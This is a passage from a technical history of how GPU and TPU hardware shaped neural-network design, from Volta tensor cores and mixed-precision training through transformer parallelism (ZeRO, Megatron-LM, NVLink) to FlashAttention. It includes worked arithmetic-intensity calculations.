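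*NVIDIA Volta Architecture* (Larkin, 2018) gives the V100 12 times the P100's peak arithmetic rate for training, but only 1.2 times its memory bandwidth. The 12-fold figure compares 16-bit arithmetic on the V100 with 32-bit arithmetic on the P100. At 16 bits on both chips, the increase was sixfold, which still raised the balance point from about 29 FLOP per byte to 139.

### Training with 16-bit numbers

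Tensor cores were useful for training only if networks could learn from 16-bit inputs, but networks were usually trained in 32 bits. According to *Deep Learning Hardware* (Dally, 2022), a 16-bit floating-point multiplier needs only about a fifth of the area and 30% of the energy of a 32-bit one.

The 16-bit format, called half precision, cannot represent numbers above 65,504 and turns numbers much smaller than 2⁻²⁴ (about 0.00000006) into zero. Just above 1, the numbers it can represent are about 0.001 apart, so if training adds 0.0002 to a weight of 1, the result rounds back to 1, however many times training repeats the step.

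Narang, Diamos and colleagues (2017), in *Mixed Precision Training*, a joint paper from Baidu and Nvidia, solved these problems with three measures:

- The computer keeps a 32-bit master copy of every weight and applies the updates to that copy. At each step it makes a 16-bit version for the matrix products.
- It multiplies the network's error by a constant before working backwards through the layers. This scales up every gradient (the number that indicates how to change a weight) by the same factor, so fewer of them become zero. It divides by the constant again before updating the weights.
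- It multiplies 16-bit numbers but adds up the products in 32 bits, as tensor cores can.

When Narang and colleagues left out the master copy, a Mandarin speech recogniser's accuracy was 80% worse in relative terms. An object-detection network failed to train without the scaling, but a factor of 8 was enough for it to train and score 77.1%, compared with 76.9% in 32-bit training. Six image classifiers, including AlexNet, matched their 32-bit accuracy without any scaling. Individual operations on the V100 ran two to six times faster when arithmetic or memory bandwidth limited them. The team did not report how much faster a whole network trained.

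Their networks were convolutional or recurrent, not transformers. The method is still used, but many developers have simplified it by using bfloat16, a 16-bit format that covers the same range as 32-bit numbers with fewer digits. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains that this makes the scaling unnecessary. The master copy remains common because, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the coarser format would lose small updates.

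### How an LSTM reads a sequence

The standard network for speech and text in 2016 was the LSTM, short for long short-term memory, which dates from 1997. It is a recurrent network, meaning that it reads a sequence one token at a time and carries a summary of what it has read, the hidden state, from each step to the next. At step t it combines the new token's numbers, $x_t$, with the previous hidden state, $h_{t-1}$:

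$$z_t = W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b.$$

W and U are weight matrices that stay the same at every step, and b is a list of constants. The result has four parts. Three of them become gates, which are lists of numbers between 0 and 1, called $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$. The fourth, $g_t$, is new content. The LSTM uses them to update a separate memory, $c_t$, and then computes its new hidden state:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t).$$

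The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. The first gate controls how much of the old memory to keep, the second how much new content to add, and the third how much of the memory to output.

To compute $h_{512}$, a chip needs $h_{511}$, which needs $h_{510}$, and so on back to the start. So a sequence of 512 tokens takes 512 sequential steps, however many multipliers the chip has.

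### How a transformer reads a sequence

The transformer has no hidden state to carry forward. In *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), each layer instead lets every token collect information directly from the others, an operation called self-attention. The layer multiplies each token's list of numbers by three weight matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. It compares a token's query with every token's key by taking the dot product (multiplying entry by entry and adding up). A function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the token's output is the weighted average of all the values. If the queries, keys and values of all tokens form the rows of matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

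$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,$$

where $d_k$ is the length of each key. The original network did this eight times in parallel in every layer, with different weights and keys of length 64. Two fully connected layers then process each token separately, widening its list from 512 numbers to 2,048 and narrowing it again. As nothing in this procedure depends on word order, the network also adds a pattern of numbers to each token that encodes its position.

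For translation, one half of the network reads the source sentence and the other produces the translation. In training, the correct translation is already known, so the chip can process all its positions at once. At each position, the network sets the scores for later tokens to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero and prevents the network from using them. When the trained network translates a new sentence, however, it has to produce one token at a time.

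Vaswani and colleagues used a table to compare how their layer and the alternatives scale for a sequence of n tokens, each represented by d numbers.

| Layer type | Operations per layer | Sequential operations | Longest path between two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | n² · d | constant | constant |
| Recurrent | n · d² | n | n |
| Convolutional (filter width k) | k · n · d² | constant | logₖ(n) |
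| Self-attention within r neighbours | r · n · d | constant | n/r |

In the second column, self-attention appears to need less computation than recurrence whenever n is less than d. But the column leaves out the products that create the queries, keys and values, which grow as n · d², like the recurrent layer's. The third column has more to do with hardware. The fourth matters for learning, because information from the first word reaches the last through one layer of attention, whereas in an LSTM it has to be preserved through every step in between.

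Training on eight P100s took 12 hours for the base transformer and 3.5 days for the large one. On a standard test of English-to-German translation, the large transformer scored 28.4 BLEU (a measure of overlap with human translations) and Google's LSTM-based translation system scored 24.6. Vaswani and colleagues estimated that each took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train. The base version scored 27.3 with a seventh of that compute. On English-to-French translation, the base version scored 38.1, below the LSTM system's 39.9, but the large version scored higher than both.

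The base transformer's training figure of 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP appears to be chip time multiplied by rated speed, not a count of useful arithmetic. It matches eight P100s running for 12 hours at 9.5 trillion FLOP/s each, which is 90% of the chip's 32-bit peak and more than a training run would normally achieve. If the other figures were calculated the same way, an architecture that left the chip partly idle would appear to need more FLOP than it did, and the comparison would combine gains from better learning with gains from better use of the hardware. Later experiments have tried to measure the gain per FLOP separately.

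Convolutional networks also run in parallel, so parallelism alone cannot explain the result. Facebook's convolutional translation model, ConvS2S, scored 25.2 on the German test and used an estimated three times as much training compute as the base transformer.

### The same layer on a V100

The difference in hardware terms is easiest to see with one weight matrix of 1,024 by 1,024 and a batch of 32 sequences, each 512 tokens long, with two bytes per number. The arithmetic is the same for both networks, as all 16,384 tokens have to pass through the matrix. The LSTM can multiply only the 32 tokens of the current step together, and it does so 512 times. The transformer multiplies all 16,384 at once. Using the formula for a layer's arithmetic intensity,

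$$\text{LSTM: } \frac{32 \cdot 1024 \cdot 1024}{32 \cdot 1024 + 1024 \cdot 1024 + 32 \cdot 1024} \approx 30,$$

$$\text{transformer: } \frac{16384 \cdot 1024 \cdot 1024}{16384 \cdot 1024 + 1024 \cdot 1024 + 16384 \cdot 1024} \approx 497.$$

To reach its peak speed, the V100 must do at least 139 FLOP for each byte it moves to or from memory. The transformer's matrix product does well over 139, while the LSTM's does too few to exceed 22% of peak.

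An LSTM of this width has four such recurrent matrices, with 8.4 MB of weights in total. They do not fit in the V100's 6 MB shared cache, so an ordinary program reads them from HBM at each step. Over all the steps, it reads 4.3 GB, which takes at least 4.8 milliseconds. The same arithmetic done as one large matrix product would take at least 1.1 milliseconds.

This somewhat exaggerates the LSTM's disadvantage. In training, all the input tokens are known in advance, so a program can compute the $W x_t$ products for every step together. Only the U half is then slow, and the ceiling for the whole layer rises to about 36% of peak. A larger batch would help more. With about 190 sequences, the recurrent product would also pass 139 FLOP per byte, and Nvidia advises using batches of more than 128 for recurrent layers on the V100. But Vaswani and colleagues note that memory limits how many long sequences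 fit in a batch. Some of the transformer's products are also small. For 512 tokens and keys of length 64, the $QK^T$ step has an intensity of only 51 FLOP per byte, though attention's own products are about 8% of the arithmetic at this width.

The same calculation gives a very different result for the P100, whose balance point at 16 bits was about 29 FLOP per byte, just below the LSTM's 30. In 32-bit arithmetic, both numbers halve, so the comparison is unchanged. Memory bandwidth would therefore hardly have slowed this LSTM on the chips that trained the first transformer, although the many small operations in each step could waste time in other ways. Nvidia describes how its engineers raised an LSTM's speed on an older card, the M40, from 0.35 to 3.9 trillion FLOP/s, more than half of peak, by combining the gates' matrix products, fusing the entry-by-entry steps and overlapping work on several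 layers. Most of the bandwidth disadvantage thus appeared with the tensor cores, which raised the arithmetic speed sixfold while the LSTM still had to load the same weights.

### Keeping the weights on the chip

An LSTM uses the same weights at every step, so a chip that can store them close to its multipliers only has to fetch them once. A GPU can hold weights in its registers as well as its cache. The V100's registers, the small memories that feed its cores directly, hold about 21 MB in total, enough for the 8.4 MB of weights in the example.

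Diamos, Sengupta and colleagues used this in *Persistent RNNs* (2016). A GPU program normally starts a new kernel for each step, and the registers lose their contents in between. The *Persistent RNNs* kernel keeps running for the whole sequence. *Sparse Persistent RNNs* (2018) describes the procedure. Each thread holds a small piece of U in its registers. At every step, the threads load the previous hidden state, multiply it by their pieces, combine their partial sums and wait for the rest of the chip to finish. *Demystifying Parallel and Distributed Deep Learning* (2018) explains that GPUs had no standard way to synchronize all their multiprocessors within a kernel, so the program had to do this itself.

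The method sustained 2.8 trillion FLOP/s on a Titan X, a consumer card, with only four sequences in a batch. The small batches used less memory, so Diamos and colleagues could train models with 12 times as many parameters on the same hardware. Volkov and Appleyard, two Nvidia engineers, say in *Advanced Optimizations of Persistent Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) that the approach can make a recurrent network compute-bound again and speed it up by an order of magnitude. Recurrent networks can therefore exceed the 22% ceiling, which limits only ordinary programs.

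Size is a more serious limit. According to *Exploring Sparsity in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017), a P100 can hold a simple recurrent network of about 2,600 units on the chip in 16-bit numbers. An LSTM has four times as many recurrent weights for the same width, so its limit is about 1,300 units on a P100, or 1,600 on a V100 if the weights fill every register. Narang and colleagues trained one language model with layers of 8,192 LSTM cells. Removing most of the weights would make room for wider networks, but the 512 steps would still have to run in order. In the example, the recurrent arithmetic of one step takes 2.1 microseconds at the V100's peak, so even a short wait after each step wastes much of the chip's capacity. A transformer gets large matrix products from ordinary library code at any width, and wider layers further raise the arithmetic intensity of those products.

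### What each side was designed for

In 2013, Google planned the first TPU for speech recognition. In July 2016, multilayer perceptrons and LSTMs made up 90% of the chip's workload, and transformers became the largest part of Google's TPU workload only years later. Academic chip designers were mostly working on convolutional networks. Jouppi and colleagues found that all nine papers on neural network accelerators at a leading computer architecture conference in 2016 dealt with convolutional networks, and only two mentioned any other kind.

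Nvidia announced the V100 in May 2017, a month before the transformer paper, and *Nvidia pulled part of the curtain off its long-anticipated Volta GPU* (2017) described its tensor cores. Engineers must have settled the design well before then. In the white paper that August, Nvidia illustrated the growth of networks with AlexNet and ResNet-152, both convolutional. It justified tensor cores by the matrix products in neural networks generally, which is enough to explain why they later suited transformers. Every major type of network at the time used dense matrix multiplication. The TPU's designers left out support for sparse matrices simply to finish sooner.

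The transformer's designers used P100 GPUs, which had no matrix units, but they wanted to remove the sequential steps that kept recurrent networks from fully using parallel hardware. The software available for GPUs influenced how they did this. An existing method, additive attention, compared queries with keys using a small neural network, while the transformer used a dot product. Vaswani and colleagues write that the two have similar theoretical complexity, but that the dot product is much faster in practice because it can use highly optimised matrix multiplication code. The dot product had learned less well than additive attention when keys were long. They suspected that the scores became so large that softmax left almost no gradient to learn from, so they divided the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$.

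## 2018–2022: models outgrow one chip, and fast links decide how they are split

The first transformer had at most 213 million weights and fitted easily on one GPU. By 2019 the largest transformers no longer fitted, mainly because training takes far more memory than storing the weights. In *ZeRO*, Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019) counted 16 bytes per weight in mixed-precision training. The 16-bit weight and its gradient take 2 bytes each. The other 12 bytes hold a 32-bit master copy of the weight and two running averages used by Adam, the usual method for updating weights. GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, therefore needed 24 GB, plus room for each layer's intermediate results. Ordinary training ran out of memory on a 32 GB GPU at about 1.4 billion weights. At 16 bytes per weight, GPT-3's 175 billion weights would take 2.8 TB, the memory of 88 such GPUs.

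Developers therefore had to divide each model among many chips. They could do this in several ways, which differ greatly in how much data the chips have to exchange.

### Ways to divide a model

In data parallelism, every chip has a complete copy of the model and processes different examples. At the end of each training step, the chips add up their gradients in an all-reduce and all make the same update. An all-reduce usually has two halves. The chips first exchange data until each has the summed gradients for its own share of the weights, and then they pass these sums around until every chip has all of them. For a model with N weights, each chip sends about N numbers in each half, or 2N per step.

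Data parallelism saves no memory, because every chip stores the same 16 bytes per weight. ZeRO, a method from Microsoft, removes the duplicates. At its mildest setting, each chip keeps the 12 bytes of optimiser data only for its own share of the weights, updates that share and sends the new weights to the others. At the second setting, each chip also discards the gradients outside its share. At the strongest, it also stores only its share of the weights and receives the rest of each layer's weights from other chips just before using them. For a model with 7.5 billion weights on 64 GPUs, the three settings reduce the memory per GPU from 120 GB to 31, 17 and 1.9 GB respectively.

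Dividing the optimiser data and gradients adds no traffic, because the update happens between the two halves of the all-reduce. Dividing the weights as well raises the traffic from 2N to 3N, because the weights must be sent once for the forward pass and again for the backward pass.

Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a group of consecutive layers, called a stage. Each chip sends only the output of its last layer to the next chip, and gradients go back the other way. But the later chips sit idle until the earlier ones finish. *GPipe* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) reduced this idle time by cutting each batch into micro-batches, so that a chip can pass one on and immediately start the next. With p stages and m micro-batches, each chip's idle time is (p − 1)/m of its computing time, or 11% for 12 stages and 96 micro-batches.

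Tensor parallelism splits each weight matrix across chips. Every chip processes every token but multiplies it by only its own part of the matrix, so the chips have to combine their results several times in each layer.

Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021) combined data, pipeline and tensor parallelism in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*. They estimated that 1,536 A100s could train a GPT-3-sized model on 300 billion tokens in 23 days, or about 21 seconds per step. The table shows roughly how much data each GPU would send per step, at two bytes per number, with 16 copies of the model, 12 stages per copy and 8 GPUs per stage.

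| Method | What a GPU sends | How often | Total per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Gradients for its weights | Once per step | 7 GB |
| Pipeline parallelism | Outputs and gradients at the edge of a stage | Twice per sequence | 10 GB |
| Tensor parallelism | Partial sums | Six times per layer per sequence | 406 GB |

Two of the six exchanges occur because the GPUs recompute intermediate results to save memory. Sending the 7 GB of gradients over the network would take about 0.3 seconds, but the 406 GB of partial sums would take 16 seconds.

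ZeRO's strongest setting would make pipeline and tensor parallelism unnecessary if the network were fast enough. For a model of GPT-3's size, each GPU must transfer 3N two-byte numbers per step, or about 1 TB. That takes 42 seconds over a 200-gigabit port, however many GPUs share the work. Narayanan and colleagues estimated that, with a fixed batch size, training with this setting would take 74 days on either 768 or 1,536 GPUs. Their own combination took 43 and 23 days, respectively. They tested ZeRO without tensor parallelism, although Rajbhandari and colleagues had combined the two for their largest models.

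### NVLink, NVSwitch and InfiniBand

Before 2016, the GPUs in a server exchanged data over PCI Express, the general-purpose connection for add-in cards, at about 16 GB/s each way. Nvidia introduced NVLink, a direct link between GPUs, with the P100. Each P100 had only four of these links, so some pairs of GPUs in an eight-GPU server had no direct connection. In 2018 Nvidia added NVSwitch, a chip that let any two of the 16 V100s in a server communicate at full NVLink speed.

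InfiniBand, a networking technology from supercomputing, lets a network card read and write another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor. Nvidia agreed to buy its main supplier, Mellanox, for $6.9 billion in March 2019 and completed the purchase in April 2020. Nvidia could then sell the GPUs, the links inside the server and the network between servers.

| Nvidia server | Year | GPUs on NVLink | NVLink per GPU, each way (GB/s) | Network per GPU, each way (GB/s) | Ratio |
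|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX-1 (P100) | 2016 | 8 | 80 | 6.25 | 13 |
| DGX-2 (V100) | 2018 | 16 | 150 | 6.25 | 24 |
| DGX A100 | 2020 | 8 | 300 | 25 | 12 |
| DGX H100 | 2022 | 8 | 450 | 50 | 9 |

The network gained on NVLink after 2018, but a GPU could still exchange data about ten times faster inside its server than outside it. (Nvidia later extended NVLink to racks of 72 GPUs, which mainly helps models with heavy all-to-all traffic.)

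Training large models did not require InfiniBand. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model over 400-gigabit Ethernet and smaller ones over InfiniBand, and tuned both networks to perform equally well.

### How Megatron-LM cuts a layer

Tensor parallelism is practical only if the chips rarely have to stop and combine their results (an all-reduce). *Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues, 2019) divides each transformer layer so that its forward pass needs only two all-reduces.

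The fully connected part of a layer multiplies its input X by a matrix A, applies GeLU (a smooth version of ReLU) to every entry, and multiplies the result by a matrix B. If two chips split A by rows, each gets a partial sum for every entry of XA. They have to add these sums before applying GeLU, because GeLU(a + b) is not the same as GeLU(a) + GeLU(b).

Shoeybi and colleagues split A by columns instead. Each chip then has finished values for half of the entries and can apply GeLU to them straight away:

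$$Y_1 = \text{GeLU}(XA_1), \qquad Y_2 = \text{GeLU}(XA_2).$$

They split B by rows, so that each chip already has the values that its half of B multiplies:

$$Z = Y_1B_1 + Y_2B_2.$$

Only this last addition requires an all-reduce.

Attention is just as easy to divide, because the attention operations in a layer, called heads, do not depend on one another. Each chip computes the queries, keys, values and averages for some of the heads on its own. The matrix that combines the heads is split by rows, like B, which adds the other all-reduce in the forward pass. The backward pass needs two more.

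Every chip repeats small steps such as layer normalisation to avoid further traffic between chips. At the end of the network, the chips calculate the error before combining results, so for each token they exchange single numbers instead of 51,200 scores, one for each vocabulary entry. All this took only a few extra operations in PyTorch, a standard software package.

Shoeybi and colleagues started with a model of 1.2 billion weights, which ran on one V100 GPU at 39 trillion FLOP/s, or 30% of peak. They then enlarged the model along with the number of GPUs. A model with 8.3 billion weights on eight GPUs ran at 77% of eight times the single-GPU speed. Sixty-four copies of that model on 512 GPUs ran at a total of 15.1 quadrillion FLOP/s, with each GPU at about 23% of its peak. The paper's abstract gives the scaling efficiency at 512 GPUs as 76%, but its section on experiments gives 74%.

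### One layer on eight A100s

A layer of GPT-3's width shows why tensor parallelism depends so heavily on fast links. Each token is a list of 12,288 numbers. For a sequence of 2,048 tokens, the forward pass through the layer's weight matrices takes

$$24 \times 2{,}048 \times 12{,}288^2 \approx 7.4 \text{ trillion FLOP}.$$

(The products inside attention add about 3%.) Each of the eight A100s does 0.93 trillion floating-point operations, which takes 3.0 milliseconds at its peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s.

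Each all-reduce adds up matrices of 2,048 by 12,288 numbers, and each matrix takes up 50 MB at two bytes per number. If the eight chips pass pieces around a ring, each chip sends 2 × 7/8 of that amount, or 88 MB. For the two all-reduces, each chip sends 176 MB.

Over NVLink, at 300 GB/s each way, this takes about 0.6 milliseconds. It would take about 7 milliseconds if the eight GPUs were in eight different servers, each with one 200-gigabit InfiniBand port. The next matrix product needs the finished sum, so the GPUs mostly sit idle until it arrives. They would compute for 83% of the time with NVLink and 30% with InfiniBand.

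For a layer of width h on t chips, the forward pass performs

$$\frac{24sh^2/t}{8sh(t-1)/t} = \frac{3h}{t-1}$$

The number of tokens, s, again cancels out of the FLOP per byte sent, so only a wider layer raises that ratio. On eight A100s, the arithmetic takes as long as the traffic at a width of about 2,400 with NVLink and 29,000 with InfiniBand. The backward pass does twice as much arithmetic for the same traffic, which lowers the InfiniBand figure for a whole training step to about 19,000, still much wider than GPT-3.

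A group that fills two servers should lose less than this, since all the network cards in each server can share the traffic, but the loss can still be severe. When Rajbhandari and colleagues used Megatron-LM to split a model with 40 billion weights across two V100 servers, it ran at less than 5% of peak. On A100s, Narayanan and colleagues got the best speed when each tensor-parallel group filled exactly one eight-GPU server, and a poor combination of tensor and pipeline parallelism could halve the speed. For Llama 3, Meta also kept tensor parallelism inside the server and used the network for pipeline and data parallelism, which can tolerate longer delays.

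### Scaling laws and GPT-3

In January 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI gave developers a reason to pay for machines like these. They trained transformers of many sizes and measured the loss, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. When the size of the model suited the compute C, the loss followed a simple curve:

$$L \propto C^{-0.05}.$$

Ten times the compute reduced the loss by about 11%. The gain was small for the money but predictable, so a developer could estimate the benefit of a large cluster before buying it. Kaplan's group also concluded that most of any extra compute should go into a larger model, and that the balance between width and depth made little difference. Most of the extra computation in a larger dense transformer consists of larger matrix products, which matrix units handle well.

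OpenAI trained GPT-3 the same year. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) puts GPT-3's training compute at 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, which Narayanan and colleagues estimate would take a single V100 about 288 years. They say OpenAI used roughly 10,000 GPUs. Even with unlimited memory, data parallelism alone could not have used that many, because each training step processed only about 1,536 sequences and each GPU needs at least one. OpenAI split individual matrices across GPUs and also placed different layers on different GPUs, using a cluster that Microsoft had built.

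In 2022, researchers at DeepMind corrected earlier advice about model size when they found that training data should grow about as fast as the model, which meant GPT-3 was too large for its data. The case for buying compute remained as strong as before. Meta fitted its own curves to training runs of up to 10²² FLOP and extrapolated them to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which gave a model with 402 billion weights trained on 16.55 trillion tokens. The Llama 3 model it then trained had 405 billion weights, 2.3 times as many as GPT-3, but used 121 times the compute.

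These curves describe how much a dense transformer gains from more compute, but not whether another architecture or a better training method would bring a larger gain for the same money.

### How much of the peak speed training runs use

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak FLOP/s used for arithmetic the model requires, not counting arithmetic the chip repeats to save memory.

| Model | Chips | Utilisation |
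|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | V100 | 21% |
| PaLM, 540 billion weights (2022) | 6,144 TPU v4 | 46% |
| Nvidia test, 530 billion weights (2022) | 2,240 A100 | 54% |
| MegaScale test, 175 billion weights (2024) | 12,288 Nvidia GPUs | 55% |
| Llama 3, 405 billion weights (2024) | 8,192 to 16,384 H100 | 38–43% |

The figures for GPT-3 and PaLM, a Google language model, come from the 2022 PaLM paper. In Nvidia's test, Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues raised utilisation from 42% to 54% by eliminating most of the repeated arithmetic (*Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, 2022). *MegaScale* (2024) calls communication the major bottleneck in large-scale training. In its tests, overlapping more of the communication with the arithmetic added 6.2 percentage points to utilisation, while faster kernels added 1.7.

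Llama 3's utilisation fell from 43% to 41% when Meta doubled the number of GPUs but kept the batch size the same, which left each copy of the model with half as many sequences for its pipeline. The H100 is also harder to keep busy than the A100, because its peak arithmetic rate is 3.2 times as high but NVLink is only 1.5 times as fast and the network twice as fast.

Some published figures look higher because they are calculated differently. Narayanan and colleagues reported up to 52% of peak in 2021, but this counts a repeated forward pass, without which the figure would be 39%. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) reports an average of about 60% for a large language model. That probably also counts repeated arithmetic, because PaLM, which Google trained on the same chips, reached 57.8% with repeated arithmetic included. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022) reports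 76% for a trained model processing large batches of input, which requires no backward pass or gradient exchange. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) warns that 4-bit training can exceed 100% when researchers divide its speed by the chip's 16-bit peak.

On the strict count, newer chips have not always brought higher utilisation. *Mecellem Models* (2026) reports medians of 19 to 21% for two small models on H100s. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21% on Nvidia's B300 for a model that uses only some of its weights for each token, or 18% including the slow periods after restarts. These are ordinary results rather than record attempts, but they show that a training run can leave most of an expensive chip's capacity unused.

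### Which way the dependence ran

The transformer was easy to split because its layers are all alike. Huang and colleagues compared it with AmoebaNet, a convolutional network whose layers differ in size. Going from two TPUs to eight made the transformer 3.5 times as fast and AmoebaNet 2.9 times, because some of AmoebaNet's stages had more work than others. Megatron-LM's method also relies on independent attention heads, which Vaswani and colleagues had introduced for a model that fitted on one GPU. Nobody had designed them for tensor parallelism. (Mamba, a later recurrent design, at first needed two all-reduces per block where attention needs one.)

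Fast links made wide layers practical, but developers could have built large models without such links. Huang and colleagues also ran a transformer as a pipeline on P100s without NVLink, and it was still 3.3 times as fast on eight GPUs as on two. If width and depth matter as little as Kaplan's group found, a developer with slow links could have built a deeper, narrower model.

Without tensor parallelism, it would have been hard to use enough chips at once. Suppose 10,000 GPUs train GPT-3 with one GPU for each of its 96 layers. That makes 104 copies of the model, each processing about 15 sequences per step. By the pipeline formula, each GPU would be idle for more than six times as long as it computes. With eight-way tensor parallelism and 12 pipeline stages, the idle time falls to about 0.7 of the computing time. NVLink therefore affected how quickly a model of this size could be trained more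 than whether it could be trained at all.

Once developers had such machines, they adjusted their models to fit them. OpenAI chose the exact dimensions of each GPT-3 model partly to spread the work evenly across GPUs, since the loss was not very sensitive to these dimensions. Llama 3 has 126 layers because Meta removed one from each end of the pipeline, where the chips had extra work. Google went further with PaLM and ran the attention and fully connected parts of each layer side by side instead of one after the other, which made training about 15% faster. The change slightly reduced quality in a model with 8 billion weights, but not in one with 62 billion.

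Hardware designers also responded to the models. By October 2022, transformers accounted for 57% of the training on Google's TPU v4, according to Jouppi and colleagues. A TPU v4 system connects up to 4,096 chips over Google's own links, and optical switches can rearrange those links for each job. A user might choose a long, thin arrangement for a pipeline, or a cube for traffic between all the chips. In the paper's examples, choosing the arrangement and the way the model was split across chips to suit each model made training 1.2 to 2.3 times faster.

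Cerebras, a chip company, tried to avoid splitting matrices between chips by making a processor from an entire silicon wafer, which it released in 2019. Kundu, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with NVIDIA GPU-Based Systems*, explain that the system keeps the weights in separate memory and sends them to the wafer one layer at a time. They estimate that a rack of Nvidia's B200s provides about 1.5 times as much peak 16-bit speed per watt and dollar as the Cerebras system, but they did not compare actual training runs.

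Larger models sometimes needed design changes as well as more chips. Earlier researchers had found that BERT-style transformers became less accurate beyond 336 million weights. Shoeybi and colleagues had the hardware to train much larger ones, but they also had to change where each layer applied its normalisation. Accuracy then improved steadily with size, up to 3.9 billion weights.

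## 2022–2026: attention is rewritten for each generation of chip

By 2022, ordinary library code ran most of a transformer's matrix products efficiently. Nearly all of attention's arithmetic is in two matrix products, one that compares queries with keys and one that averages the values, but attention was still slow because of softmax, the step between them. Programmers have since rewritten attention for three generations of Nvidia chip. The main obstacle was memory traffic on the A100, idle matrix units on the H100 and exponentials on the B200.

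### Why attention was slow

For one attention head of width 128 and a sequence of 8,192 tokens, the queries, keys, values and output are each 8,192-by-128 matrices. Together they take up 8.4 MB at two bytes per number. The matrix of scores has an entry for every pair of tokens, so it has 67 million entries and takes up 134 MB.

A standard program computed attention with three kernels. The first multiplied queries by keys and wrote the scores to HBM. The second read the scores, applied softmax and wrote the weights back. The third read the weights and multiplied them by the values. A 134 MB matrix therefore crossed the memory connection four times, or 537 MB in total. The two matrix multiplications take 34 billion FLOP, so attention does about 63 FLOP per byte. By the roofline rule, this ratio limits an A100 to 41% of its peak and an H100 to 21%. Real programs often did worse, because masking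 and dropout could each add another read and write.

If only the inputs and the output had to move, the intensity would be about 4,096 FLOP per byte, far more than any of these chips needs. But softmax makes the three kernels hard to fuse, because it divides every weight by a sum over the whole row. A simple fused kernel would therefore have to hold complete rows of scores on the chip. The rows for 128 queries would take 2.1 MB, but each A100 multiprocessor has only 192 KB.

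Many researchers had tried to speed up attention by approximating it with fewer FLOP. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) points out that many of these methods ran no faster in practice, mainly because they reduced arithmetic but ignored memory traffic.

### FlashAttention, step by step

FlashAttention computes the same result as standard attention, apart from rounding, without ever writing the score matrix to HBM. It divides the queries, keys and values into blocks and works through the score matrix one tile at a time:

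1. Load a block of keys, the matching values and a block of queries into on-chip memory.
2. Compute the scores for this tile.
3. Turn them into unnormalised weights, multiply these by the values and add the result to a running output for each query.
4. Discard the scores and move on to the next tile.

The third step needs some care. Exponentials of large scores overflow, so softmax programs first subtract the largest score in the row. This does not change the result, because it scales the weights and their sum by the same factor. A program that sees one tile at a time does not yet know the largest score, so it keeps a running maximum m and a running sum ℓ for each row. When tile j arrives with scores $S_j$ and values $V_j$, it updates them and the output O as follows:

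$$m_j = \max(m_{j-1}, \max S_j),$$

$$\ell_j = e^{m_{j-1}-m_j}\,\ell_{j-1} + \sum e^{S_j-m_j},$$

$$O_j = e^{m_{j-1}-m_j}\,O_{j-1} + e^{S_j-m_j}V_j.$$

After the last tile it divides O by ℓ. (The first version of FlashAttention did this division at every tile.)

Suppose a row has the scores 1 and 3 in its first tile and 5 and 2 in its second. After the first tile, the maximum is 3 and the sum is e⁻² + 1 = 1.135. The second tile raises the maximum to 5, so the program multiplies the old sum by e⁻², which gives 0.154, and adds 1 + e⁻³ for the new scores. The total is 1.203, exactly what it would get from all four scores at once.

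Training also needs the attention weights in the backward pass. FlashAttention stores only the output and each row's maximum and sum, then recomputes each tile of weights on the chip during that pass. Its extra memory grows in proportion to the sequence length rather than to its square.

Dao and colleagues timed standard attention and FlashAttention on an A100 with the dimensions of a medium-sized GPT-2, processing 64 sequences of 1,024 tokens. Standard attention moved 40.3 GB to and from memory and took 41.7 milliseconds for the forward and backward passes. FlashAttention did 13% more arithmetic but moved only 4.4 GB and took 7.3 milliseconds. At the A100's memory bandwidth of 1.5 to 2 TB/s, moving the data accounts for about half or more of standard attention's time and less than half of FlashAttention's.

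The amount of traffic depends on the size of the on-chip memory. If that memory holds M numbers, a block of keys and values fills most of it, so the program makes about Nd/M passes over the queries for a sequence of N tokens and a head of width d. Each pass moves about Nd numbers, so the total grows as

$$\frac{N^2d^2}{M}.$$

Doubling the on-chip memory therefore halves the traffic. Dao and colleagues also proved that no exact method can improve on this growth rate for every memory size.

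GPT-2 trained up to three times as fast with FlashAttention as with a widely used standard program. BERT-Large, with only 512 tokens per sequence, trained 15% faster than the record in an industry benchmark. FlashAttention also needed less memory, which allowed longer inputs. A transformer using it scored 61.4% on Path-X, a test with sequences of about 16,000 tokens on which earlier transformers had done no better than guessing.

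These results bear on whether hardware determines which architectures people use. Approximate attention needed fewer FLOPs, but exact attention became faster on short sequences once FlashAttention provided a kernel that suited the GPU. Some approximations were still faster than FlashAttention beyond about 1,000 tokens, so speed alone cannot explain why exact attention remained common.

### Versions 2 and 3

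*FlashAttention-2* (2023) kept the same mathematics but divided the work differently. It splits a single long sequence among many multiprocessors, so a small batch can still use the whole chip. It was 1.7 to 3 times as fast as the first version and reached 230 trillion FLOP/s on an A100, 73% of peak.

The same program used the H100 less efficiently. That chip can copy data and multiply matrices while its ordinary cores do other work, but only if the program is organised for it.

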